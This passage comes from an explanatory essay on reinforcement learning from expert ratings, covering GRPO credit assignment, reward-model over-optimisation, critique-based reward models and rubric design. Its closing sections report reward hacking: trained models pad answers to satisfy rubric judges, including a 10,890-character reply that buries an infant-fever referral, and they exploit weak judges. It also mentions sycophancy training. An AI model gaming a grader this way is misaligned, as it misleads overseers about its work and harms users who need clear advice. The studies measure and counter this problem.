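| The word "shimmering" | 85, 55 and 40 | 0 |

The best draft contains "shimmering", but so do the two worst, so the effects of their scores on that word cancel out. Training reinforces the plain last line most strongly, and length almost as much. Four drafts are too few to show whether the poet cares about length, but accidental associations tend to cancel out over thousands of prompts.

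Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, show mathematically that with pass-or-fail rewards, GRPO strengthens features that are more common in successful attempts than in failed ones, and weakens features that are more common in failures. They compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning, which discards the failures and trains the model to imitate the successes. The task was to shorten strings of letters by fixed rules, so software could check every step. Both methods led the model to try shortcuts. With rejection fine-tuning, most were invalid because the model copied any bad steps in successful attempts, while with GRPO, invalid shortcuts stayed rare. A developer who trains only on the poems a poet liked therefore loses the evidence that the rejected poems provide about what the poet liked in the others.

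Training signals that apply to a whole reply can also change the wrong part of it. In *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models*, Ling, Kong and colleagues (2026) tried to stop two small models from flattering users. Their training made whole sycophantic replies less likely. Many of these replies began with a phrase such as "You are absolutely right!", and the opening words received a disproportionate share of the change. A model could meet the training objective by dropping the phrase and keeping the flattery, so the researchers reduced the weight of the first 15 tokens to a tenth or less. For one model, Llama 3 8B, this barely changed measured sycophancy, but an automatic judge preferred 88% of the trained model's stories to the original model's, up from 84%.

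A more general remedy is to estimate credit token by token. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (Manvi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) trains a second model to predict a draft's final reward after each token. To make prediction easier, this model also sees other drafts for the same prompt, with their rewards. A token gets credit if the prediction rises and blame if it falls. For a poem, the predicted score might be 60 after the second line, 50 after a clumsy third line and 85 after the last. Policies trained with these estimates improved faster.

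Other methods divide the reward differently. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) splits one preference reward among the sentences of a reply and then among the tokens of each sentence. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) deals with several rewards at once, which a rubric also produces. Whether a poem names the goldfish depends on a word or two, and equal shares would spread most of that reward over unrelated words. In training to write database queries, assigning each reward to the relevant tokens took 60 steps to pass the accuracy that equal shares reached in 100.

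These methods are harder to apply to poems than to database queries. The estimator has to predict a poet's score from half a poem. The last line may also work only because of something in the third line, in which case there is no correct way to divide the credit between the two lines.

### What the expert can't put into words

A poet may prefer plain endings without having noticed it. If the poet keeps giving higher scores to drafts with plain endings, the model will write more of them, even though nobody has described the preference. A rubric can't capture such a preference, because someone has to write each criterion. In the experiment with strings of letters, the reward depended only on the format and the final letter, yet the model learned valid shortcuts that nobody had shown it or asked for.

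A model learns accidental features in the same way. Suppose the poet doesn't care about length, but longer poems have more chances to contain a striking line and so tend to score higher. Training will then favour longer poems. Length and plain endings are both consistently associated with the score, and the scores don't show which of the two the poet would defend. A developer can reduce the problem by showing the poet drafts of equal length, or by checking whether length still predicts the score among otherwise similar poems. These methods work only for features the developer thinks of.

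The algorithm can introduce a length bias that reflects no rater's preference. GRPO as usually written divides each draft's effect by its number of tokens. A bad draft with an advantage of −1.23 contributes about −0.012 per token if it has 100 tokens, but only −0.003 if it has 400. Liu and colleagues found that this makes incorrect answers grow longer during training, and that removing the division prevents it. For correct answers, the bias favors shorter ones. They found the same division in several popular implementations of PPO, an older algorithm.

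### Where training would end if it worked perfectly

An advantage determines a single step. To see where a long run leads, we can return to the reward with a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. If training maximised that reward perfectly, the policy would become

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\rho(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here ρ is the starting model's probability for output y, r is its score, β is the weight of the penalty, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. At the best policy π, the score minus the penalty, r − β log(π/ρ), must be the same for every output. Otherwise, moving some probability from an output where this quantity is low to one where it is high would improve the policy. Solving for π gives the formula.

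Suppose a model writes three kinds of goldfish poem, and β is 0.5:

| Kind of poem | Starting probability | Score | e^(r/β) | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.90 | 0 | 1 | 0.900 | 42.6% |
| Good | 0.09 | 1 | 7.39 | 0.665 | 31.5% |
| Excellent | 0.01 | 2 | 54.6 | 0.546 | 25.9% |

Excellent poems become 26 times as common, but ordinary ones are still the most common because the model produced so many of them to begin with. A kind of poem with a starting probability of zero would stay at zero, since any multiple of zero is zero.

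Language models give every possible text a nonzero probability, but an output with a one-in-a-million chance will almost never appear among 16 drafts, and the algorithm can learn only from those drafts. The formula assumes that training takes every possible output into account. Real training doesn't, but it does generalise. If plain endings do well in poems about goldfish, they may become more likely in poems about war, including poems the model would never have written before.

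### How much information a rating contains

In information theory, one bit is the amount of information needed to answer a question with two equally likely answers. A choice between two poems contains at most one bit. A score from 0 to 100 has 101 possible values, so it contains at most log₂ 101, or about 6.7 bits.

Noise lowers both figures. If each poem is equally likely to be the better one and the poet picks it with probability p, the choice contains

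$$I = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is 0.53 bits at 90% accuracy, 0.19 at 75% and 0.03 at 60%. For scores, if both quality and noise follow a normal distribution, the information is ½ log₂(1/(1 − ICC)), where the ICC is the measure of agreement used for the psychiatrists. At an ICC of 0.2, roughly theirs for correctness, a score contains 0.16 bits. That is about as much as a choice that is right 73% of the time. At an ICC of 0.8, it contains 1.16 bits.

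Ziegler and colleagues used 5,000 choices for each style task. Those choices contain at most 5,000 bits, which would fit in 625 characters of plain text, or about a hundred words. A reward model trained on them may score two million passages, but the scores can't contain more information about the raters' taste than the choices did.

John Schulman and colleagues make a similar calculation in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025). A model learning from examples gets information from every token, while a model learning from a reward gets roughly one bit per attempt, however long the attempt is. When attempts are thousands of tokens long, reinforcement learning therefore provides about a thousandth as much information per token as learning from examples does. In one of their experiments, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems, so the run provided around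 320,000 bits.

They tested a consequence of this with LoRA, a method that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of extra parameters. The smallest version for an eight-billion-parameter model has three million parameters, which should be more than enough to store 320,000 bits. In reinforcement learning, this version did as well as training all eight billion parameters, but small versions ran out of capacity when trained on large sets of examples. These results fit the argument, although they don't show that each attempt provides one bit.

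*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) calls the method's success puzzling for this reason. Part of the answer may be that selecting an existing behavior takes much less information than specifying a new one. Selecting something a model already does 1% of the time takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, while specifying a 100-word poem from scratch takes around 500 bits, at the usual rough estimate of one bit per letter. A few thousand ratings could therefore change a model's style a great deal if it can already write in the style the poet wants, but they are much less likely to teach it a form of poetry it has never seen.

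### Whether training adds new abilities

The formula and the bit count both suggest that reinforcement learning mainly brings out what a model could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this on mathematics, programming and problems with images in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. A large k reveals rare abilities, because a model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each try has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 128 tries.

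Yue and colleagues found that the trained models did better on a single try, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of tries. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters scored about nine percentage points higher than its trained version at 128 tries. Nearly all the problems a trained model could solve were ones its original could also solve. The original model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, so they were not new to it. Lucky guesses don't explain the result. The researchers read the original model's working on 25 of the hardest problems it had answered correctly in a set of school mathematics, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them.

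Other experiments show that training can do more than this. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) took a puzzle game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots, and rewrote it in a programming language of their own so the model could not have seen solutions. On one family of puzzles, a small model solved nothing in 128 tries. Training with a pass-or-fail reward didn't help, because every draft scored zero, so every advantage was zero. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test a program passed, and switched to pass-or-fail after about 100 steps. The model still succeeded less than 1% of the time for another 450 steps, after which its success rate suddenly rose to nearly 100%.

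Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to combine skills it already has. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model several ways of transforming a string of letters, then used reinforcement learning on problems that applied two in a row. The model learned to handle combinations it had not seen, including some of more than two transformations. Next-token training on the same data did not produce this ability, and neither did reinforcement learning on single transformations, so the training problems had to require combination. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found similar generalisation in a number puzzle, where training on small problems helped with larger ones and with unfamiliar solution structures.

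Abdulsalam and colleagues could see how such combinations form. If the rules allow "ae" to become "c" and "bc" to become "a", the original model would shorten "bae" in two steps, while the trained model learned to go straight to "a". The shortcut mattered because the hardest problems were too long to solve one rule at a time within the token limit. On the two hardest levels, the original model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 tries, while the trained model could solve such problems within 16 tries.

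They then trained Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, to simplify logic circuits. Within 16 tries, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 circuits at four levels of difficulty. The starting model rarely solved any of these in 1,024 tries. That doesn't prove it could never find a solution, since one with a one-in-10,000 chance per try would turn up only about 10% of the time, but a solution that rare would be of little use. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) also warns against treating pass@k, the share of problems solved within k tries, as a perfect measure.

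So reinforcement learning can add something, contrary to the strict claim that it adds nothing, but what it can add depends heavily on earlier training. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model learned to solve problems with three to five parts only if its earlier examples had included some with two parts. Knowing the separate skills was not enough, which conflicts with the results of Yuan and colleagues. Abdulsalam and colleagues found that shortcuts emerged reliably only when the simplifying steps in the original training data had often followed one another directly. A similar number of more scattered steps didn't have the same effect.

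The dispute continues, according to *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026). Differences in earlier training may explain some of the conflict. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning widened the range of problems a model could solve when applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint. Its explanation is that models already trained on worked solutions to the same questions have less left to discover. Tasks with many steps may also leave more room for new abilities. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) cites evidence that agents, which act repeatedly and see the results, can go beyond the original model's limits.

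Nearly all of these experiments use verifiable rewards. Expert ratings have an advantage over pass-or-fail checks because a model can learn from a choice between bad drafts. But the factory puzzles required hundreds of steps with almost no success, and a checker that couldn't be fooled. A reward model that imitates a poet's ratings is less dependable over such a long run. Measuring the result would also be expensive. Paying a poet $150 an hour to spend a minute on each poem would cost $256,000 for 1,024 poems on each of 100 prompts. Until someone runs a cheaper test, it seems safest to assume that a few thousand expert ratings mostly change how often a model uses abilities it already has.

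### Loss of variety

A trained model usually produces less varied output than the original. The formula for perfect training shows why this depends on the drift penalty. These are the final probabilities for the three kinds of goldfish poem with different values of β:

| β | Ordinary | Good | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.9% | 20.1% | 6.1% |
| 0.5 | 42.6% | 31.5% | 25.9% |
| 0.25 | 2.5% | 13.8% | 83.7% |
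| 0.1 | 0.00% | 0.04% | 99.96% |

Weak training makes the mixture more even because it makes the rare kinds more common. Strong training then leaves almost only the kind with the highest score. This would be welcome if "excellent" covered many different poems, but strong training also magnifies small differences in score, as with the cautious and warm replies that divided experts 60 to 40.

Even equal scores may not preserve variety in practice. If one theme happens to appear in more of the good drafts early on, training makes it more likely to appear in the next batch, where it has more chances to be rewarded. The drift penalty pulls the model back towards its original mixture of themes, and without it nothing corrects the chance imbalance.

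The best measurements come from mathematics and programming, where a fall in success over many tries suggests that a model is exploring fewer approaches. In one run reported in *What Broke & Why* (2026), training raised success on a single try by 2.1 percentage points but lowered success in 64 tries from 66.7% to 63.3%. Yue and colleagues found that training raised single-try success on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share solved in 256 tries. Sampling words more randomly from the trained model didn't close the gap with the original, and neither did a small drift penalty. The penalty should in theory preserve variety, but it left single-try success about the same and made success in 128 tries much lower, so developers need to measure a penalty's effect instead of assuming it works.

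An overall fall can hide gains on individual problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked each problem and found that some became solvable during training while others stopped being solvable. Updating the model only on the hardest problems raised its success rate within 256 tries above the original model's on difficult benchmarks. For poetry, the equivalent might be to stop training on a type of request once most of the drafts are good.

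Loss of variety probably matters more for poems than for mathematics. One reliable method for solving an equation is enough, but a parent who asks for five poems wants five different ones. A poet who scores drafts one at a time cannot object that they are all alike. The developer could have the poet rate whole sets of drafts, though each rating would take longer.

### Learning from examples and from conversation

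Examples give a model more information than scores do, and they can also show it something it would never have tried. Yue and colleagues tested a model that had learned from a stronger model's worked solutions, and it did better than the same model before that training, no matter how many attempts both were given.

Examples can have a large effect on literary style. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked trained writers and language models to imitate well-known authors. When the models were only prompted, expert readers strongly preferred the human imitations. After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on an author's books, expert readers preferred the model's. This method depends on having books to learn from, and it teaches the model to write like a particular author. If a developer wants poems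 that are good in a way no one has yet written, there are no examples to train on.

Imitation also has limits that training on scores avoids. In the string experiments by Yuan and colleagues, only reinforcement learning produced new combinations. Abdulsalam and colleagues found that imitating successful attempts improved the model faster at first but then stopped helping, while reinforcement learning kept improving it. This suggests buying some examples to make the model able to write in a style, then using ratings to make the good versions common.

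An expert can also teach a model by conversation, without changing its parameters. *Creating a digital poet* (Tohar, Hayat and Leshem, 2026) describes a seven-month poetry workshop for GPT-4 in Hebrew. In each session the researchers introduced a principle, asked for poems that followed it, criticised them and asked for revisions. The model then summarised the principle, and the summary went into the prompt for later sessions. A commercial publisher later released a collection of the poems, after its editor removed a few and changed the order.

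Fifty humanities students and graduates then each read three of the model's poems and three by established poets, and guessed which were human. They labelled 54% of the human poems and 52% of the model's as human, so they could barely tell them apart, if at all. But the test doesn't show that the workshop helped, because it included no poems that GPT-4 had written without one. Lay readers in Porter and Machery's experiment had already failed to recognise English poems that ChatGPT 3.5 wrote without a workshop. Tohar and colleagues also chose 18 of the 30 poems that the model wrote for the test, to avoid near-duplicates and cover more subjects. The test didn't measure the poems' quality, since readers judged only who had written them.

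GPT-4 did not learn to use rhyme and metre consistently in the workshop. The researchers suggest that a model which predicts one word at a time can't plan ahead as rhyme requires. This can't be the whole explanation, since ChatGPT 3.5 also predicts one word at a time and wrote many rhymed stanzas in English. GPT-4 may have been trained on too little formal Hebrew verse.

Conversation avoids some of the problems with scores. The poet can say which line is weak and why, and anyone can read the model's summary of the lesson and correct it. But the model follows these lessons only when they are in its prompt, while training on scores changes what it writes for everyone. Conversation also can't teach a preference that the poet is unable to describe.

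## Making a few ratings go further, and over-optimisation

A training run can use 100,000 graded outputs or more. If an expert took 15 minutes to read, criticise and score a short story, grading 100,000 would take 25,000 hours and cost $3.75 million at the poet's $150 an hour. Most developers can pay for at most hundreds or thousands of expert ratings, so a reward model has to grade the rest. The reward model only approximates the expert's ratings, so training also makes the outputs it overrates more common.

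### Where the curve peaks

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when training goes on too long. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model from the InstructGPT project instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models to predict the labels. They then trained policies on a small reward model's score and tracked the large model's score, which they called the gold score. Both scores rose at first, but later the gold score fell while the small model's score kept rising.

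For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed this curve:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and the starting model, so it measures how far training has moved the policy. The starting model's gold score counts as zero. The constants a and b depend on the reward model: a sets the early gain, and b sets how quickly the gain wears off. The slope of the curve is a − b ln d − b, which is zero at the peak:

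$$d^* = e^{a/b - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = b\,d^*$$

If a is 1 and b is 0.5, the gold score peaks at a distance of 2.72, with a gain of 1.36. The gain falls to zero at a distance of 7.39, and beyond that the policy is worse than the model it started from. If a better reward model lowers b to 0.4, the peak moves to 4.48 and the gain rises to 1.79. In the experiments, larger reward models had a lower b, while a hardly changed. A policy five times larger peaked at almost the same distance.

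Gao and colleagues chose this formula because it fitted their data, not because a theory predicted it, and it fails very close to the starting model, where its slope is infinite. The formula has held up fairly well since. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that it also fits methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Gao and colleagues warned that the formula may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate a reward model, which their models could not do.

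For the gold score to fall, the reward model must be wrong about unusual outputs in a consistent direction. For example, a reward model that has learned to favour length will keep rewarding it in answers far longer than any in the rated sample. Random errors can't explain the fall. Suppose the reward model's score is the true quality plus random noise, and the two vary equally. Poems that score 2 points above average would then be 1 point better than average in true quality. During training, true quality would rise half as much as the score, but it would keep rising.

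### How far a given number of ratings can go

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models in the 2022 experiments did little better than guessing, whatever their size. Above that, more comparisons helped, but Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one:

$$\text{gain} \;\propto\; \sqrt{\min(\ln M,\; K)}$$

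M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. The logarithm appears because training on comparisons resembles picking the best of n random draws. When the draws come from a normal distribution and n is large, the best one lies roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean, so each doubling of n adds less than the one before. By this formula, going from 5,000 comparisons to 50,000 raises the achievable gain by only about 13%.

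The formula also suggests training until K is near ln M. Stopping well below that leaves some of the gain unused, while once K is well above it, further training can't help and may do harm. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify only about 2.3 (ln 10) more units of KL divergence.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again using a large reward model as the rater. The curve fitted closely, even when they added enough noise to change a third of the labels. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the square-root form is less certain than the slow growth.

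### Stopping early and asking again

A developer can limit over-optimisation by stopping when the gold score is near its peak. In the 2022 experiments, the penalty for drifting from the starting model had the same effect as stopping early. It didn't raise the gold score a policy reached at a given distance from that model. Gao and colleagues thought this result might depend on their settings.

Another option is to keep updating the reward model on fresh ratings, which had helped Ziegler and colleagues with summaries. Anthropic also did this with human raters in 2022. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes weekly updates of both the reward model and the policy. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and a and b stay the same throughout, adding up the rounds gives

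$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(a - b \ln \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(a - b \ln d) + b\,d \ln k$$

The last term is the benefit of asking for ratings again. In the example above, a single round has lost its whole gain at a distance of 7.39, while four rounds covering the same total distance would gain 5.1. The formula is too optimistic for large k, since it implies that the gain grows without limit as the rounds get shorter. In the simulations in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), over-optimisation shrank from round to round, but the improvements levelled off after about three rounds.

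### Training on a few thousand critiques

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, combined stopping with fresh feedback and used written critiques as well as scores. They used a stronger language model in place of human experts, which let them measure how much a policy would gain if an expert could grade everything.

In one task, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote 1,000-word short stories on topics of one to five words. Claude Opus 4.1 played the expert, with instructions to value coherence and to dislike clichés and explicit philosophical musing. It wrote a detailed critique of each story, then scored the story from 0 to 100.

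The other task came from alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, read a research proposal and wrote a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment that one researcher could finish in about a week. The roughly 360 proposals came from two training programmes for alignment researchers. Claude Opus 4.5 stood in for the expert and scored the plans on a scale where 50 meant a plan that a median alignment researcher might write and 100 meant a plan from a world-class researcher.

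In both tasks the reward model started as a copy of the policy's own model, with instructions to grade. The basic loop had four steps:

1. Train the policy for 50 steps on the reward model's scores.
2. Have the expert grade about 100 new outputs. If the average has not clearly fallen, go back to step 1.
3. If it has fallen, stop and collect fresh critiques of the policy's current outputs.
4. Use the critiques to update the reward model, then resume training.

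Ye and Benton checked often because they found over-optimisation hard to reverse once it had happened.

They measured success as the share of the *performance gap* recovered:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{R - R_{\text{start}}}{R_{\text{max}} - R_{\text{start}}}$$

R is the expert's average score for the trained policy, and R_start is the expert's average score for the untrained one. To find R_max, they trained a policy directly on the expert's scores, which took about 150,000 gradings for the stories. The average rose by 39 points for stories and 18 for experiment plans. They ended these runs by hand when the outputs became too alike, so R_max depends partly on their judgement of when to stop.

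| How the reward model learned | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Experiment plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback, plain grading prompt | 8% | 39% |
| Rubrics in the grading prompt | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer ratings | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on smaller sets of critiques | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on larger sets | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

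Rubrics raised the gain on the stories from about 3 points to almost 14, but on the experiment plans they were no better than the plain prompt. Haiku was already a fairly good grader, and Ye and Benton suggest that more capable models benefit less from explicit grading instructions.

Writing the rubrics took very few ratings. The expert model drafted 20 rubrics for the stories, each based on ten graded examples. Ye and Benton then averaged the scores from the three that agreed best with the expert, and choosing those three took 800 gradings. Most of the ratings therefore went to testing graders and watching for over-optimisation. A human expert would probably spend their time the same way, so a developer should allow time for checking as well as teaching.

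Nearly all the improvement from rubrics came in the first round. Later rubrics didn't raise the expert's scores further, possibly because a new prompt can do little to correct a grader whose weaknesses the policy already exploits. Giving the reward model five complete gradings instead of a rubric worked even worse.

### Changing the grader itself

Fine-tuning changes the reward model's parameters instead of its prompt. The reward model learned to write the expert's critique and then the score. These reward models were less prone to over-optimisation, so Ye and Benton collected new critiques to update them at fixed intervals of 250 to 800 steps, rather than waiting for the expert's rating to fall.

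This approach needs many critiques at the start. Training Qwen on only a few of the expert's gradings made it a worse grader, and its agreement with the expert rose only after more data. The smallest story run began with 3,000 gradings and added 1,500 every 500 steps. Reducing 150,000 critiques by a factor of twenty leaves 7,500, which would still take a human 1,875 hours and cost about $281,000 under the assumptions above. A large developer could afford that, but 7,500 critiques is far more than the "few hundred" ratings a single expert might supply.

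The freshness of the critiques mattered as well as their number. Ye and Benton used the reward models from three successive rounds of the story task to train a new policy each from scratch. The reward models from the second and third rounds recovered the whole gap, but the first-round model, trained only on the untrained model's stories, did not. All three agreed with the expert about equally well on stories like the untrained model's, but the later two were better at judging the stories a policy writes after several hundred steps of training.

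### Written feedback against scores

One reward model learned to predict only the expert's scores, without the critiques. It had as much data as the largest fine-tuning run, which recovered the full gap, but the policy still over-optimised against it within 200 steps in every round. Each update brought the reward model's scores back into line with the expert's, but the agreement soon collapsed again.

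Feedback without scores did much better. Ye and Benton showed the reward model a story along with the expert's critique, had it write its own grading, and discarded any grading that mentioned the critique. They then fine-tuned it to produce the remaining gradings from the story alone. This recovered about 80% of the gap, the same as when the reward model also saw the expert's score, so a human expert could write critiques without scoring the stories.

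If an expert criticises a story because its ending explains the theme, the reward model can apply that criticism to other stories. It would have to infer what the expert disliked if it were given only a score of 55.

But the score-only model also produced its number directly, while the others wrote a critique before scoring. Some of their advantage may come from this extra reasoning during grading rather than from what they learned. To separate the two effects, a researcher could train a reward model to reason before scoring but reward it only for matching the expert's number.

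### Choosing which outputs to rate

Choosing the outputs that are hardest for the reward model to grade may not make scarce ratings more useful. Ye and Benton tried selecting the stories on which the model's repeated grades varied most, and those on which its grades differed most from the expert's. Neither method produced better rubrics or examples than random selection. Two prompts based on the same stories differed more than the selection methods did on average.

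Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind had much more success in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026). Their system estimated how uncertain the reward model was and used this to decide which two answers to compare. It also updated the reward model and the policy after every batch of 64 choices. With fewer than 20,000 choices, it matched a conventional method that used 200,000. By extrapolation, they project a thousandfold saving with a million choices.

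The conventional method collected all its choices on the starting model's answers, so some of the tenfold saving comes from constant updating. The remaining conflict with Ye and Benton may be due to scale. Ye and Benton were choosing five or ten examples for a prompt from a pool of about 100, which leaves little room for clever selection. Asghari and colleagues chose thousands of pairs and used them to update the reward model's parameters. They too used a simulated rater, a reward model trained on real human choices.

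### When agreement with the expert is misleading

A developer would like to know whether a reward model is good enough before paying for a training run. Ye and Benton used the *advantage correlation*, which measures whether the reward model and the expert prefer the same drafts of the same prompt:

$$\rho = \text{average over prompts of} \;\; \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i^{\text{expert}} A_i^{\text{model}}$$

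G is the number of drafts, and each A is an advantage as GRPO calculates it. Suppose the reward model gives 50, 70, 60 and 80 to the four goldfish poems that the poet scored 40, 55, 60 and 85. The reward model's advantages are −1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and 1.34, and the poet's are −1.23, −0.31, 0 and 1.54. The average product is about 0.9, so the two agree closely, although they rank the middle two drafts in opposite orders.

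It is important to compare drafts written for the same prompt, because a reward model might learn that the expert scores stories about war higher than stories about goldfish. That would raise the correlation between its scores and the expert's across all stories, but it would be useless in training, which only compares drafts on the same subject.

If the reward model's scores correlate positively with the expert's ratings, a small training step on those scores should raise the expert's rating, because the drafts the expert prefers become more likely on average. But a run takes hundreds of steps, and a correlation measured on the policy's current drafts may not hold for later ones.

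A rare mistake in the reward model can therefore do great damage. Suppose the model agrees with the expert about ordinary stories, which it scores near 0, but gives a 4 to the one story in 1,000 that collapses into repetition. In a sample of drafts, its scores would still correlate positively with the expert's. With a drift penalty of 0.5, the formula for perfect training multiplies the probability of the repetitive stories by e^8, or about 3,000, relative to the others. They would then make up roughly three-quarters of the policy's output.

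Ye and Benton saw sudden failures of this kind. In one run, the expert's scores dropped sharply when the stories became extremely long and switched between languages. Their estimates, based on the size of a single step, kept predicting improvement while the expert's rating fell. They still found the correlation useful for choosing between reward models made the same way. However, measuring it cleanly takes about 1,000 gradings, a large part of a small budget.

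### What changes with a human expert

Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, on two tasks. Results varied noticeably between runs on the same data, though less than they did between methods. A more serious limitation is that the ratings came from Opus 4.1 rather than a human expert. Its scores for the same story typically varied by four or five points, but every critique reflected the same instructions and the same taste. The three psychiatrists who rated chatbot replies had different ideas of a good reply, so it would be harder to train a reward model on ratings from all three.

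The same model also supplied the feedback and the final scores. Recovering 100% of the gap means that Opus scored the outputs as highly as those of a policy trained directly on its scores. This measure doesn't show whether readers enjoyed the stories or researchers would run the experiments. If Opus has a blind spot, a policy could exploit it without lowering its score. The savings are therefore best read as evidence of how efficiently one model can learn another's judgement. A human expert's judgement may take more critiques to learn, and no one has yet measured how many more.

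### Scoring higher and answering worse

Training against a rubric can also raise the score without improving the work, which researchers call *reward hacking*. This can happen because the judge model misapplies the criteria or because the criteria leave something out.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated these causes. They trained a small model on medical and science questions, once with GPT-4o mini as the judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models then checked the verdicts. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met and measured what share the whole panel rejected. On the medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weaker judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one. The judges made similar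 kinds of mistake, such as accepting an answer that met only one half of a two-part criterion, but the weaker one made about seven times as many.

Using a stronger judge didn't prevent over-optimisation. After medical training with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when it didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers scored about one point higher for completeness, but almost three points lower for conciseness and nearly one point lower for factual correctness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, so the model learned to include more.

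Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell, without asking an expert, when to stop training. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared the probabilities it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The two probabilities drew closer while training was working. In all four main runs, this closeness peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, whereas the weak judge's score kept rising almost to the end.

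*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the over-optimisation to adding up scores on separate criteria. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and scored it on HealthBench in two ways. *Coverage* was the score under detailed criteria for each question, much like those used in training. *Appropriateness* was the score under criteria that physicians had agreed on and that training never used, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In a repeat of the experiment, most of the fall came within the first 50 steps.

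One user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral in a long answer.

When software adds up scores on separate criteria, points for easy criteria can make up for missing a hard one. Suppose a rubric for the fever question has six criteria of equal weight. Four concern urgency (giving a temperature threshold, saying that the baby's age matters, suggesting a call to a doctor and listing the signs that need emergency care), and two concern home care (fluids and light clothing). A short answer that meets the urgency criteria but ignores home care scores 4/6. A longer answer that covers everything except the emergency signs scores 5/6, although it leaves out the most important advice.

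The remedy, called ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups. An answer earns a group's combined weight only if it meets every criterion in that group. In the example, the short answer still scores 4/6, but the longer one drops to 2/6. Each group also has a failure condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit.

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
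| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| The same, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| The same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| The same criteria, one overall mark | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Shorter answers alone barely helped, so length wasn't the main cause. A strong drift penalty restored appropriateness only by almost stopping the model from learning. Grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the loss without changing their wording. But ProRubric did barely better than the much simpler method of having the judge read the whole checklist and give one overall mark. Gunjal and colleagues had also found a slight advantage for an overall mark.

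ProRubric also left the model's appropriateness score well below where it was before training. Software still adds up the groups' scores, so a policy can still raise its reward by adding material. Merging everything into a single all-or-nothing group didn't solve this, because all the answers to a prompt then received the same reward about two-thirds of the time, and the policy learned nothing from them.

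The damage depended on the subject. With separate criteria, a general measure of appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. The researchers don't know why writing improved. Language models did all the scoring, and they have a poor record of judging literary quality, so the writing result may be unreliable. In medicine, the main judging model agreed with physicians almost as well as physicians agreed with one another.

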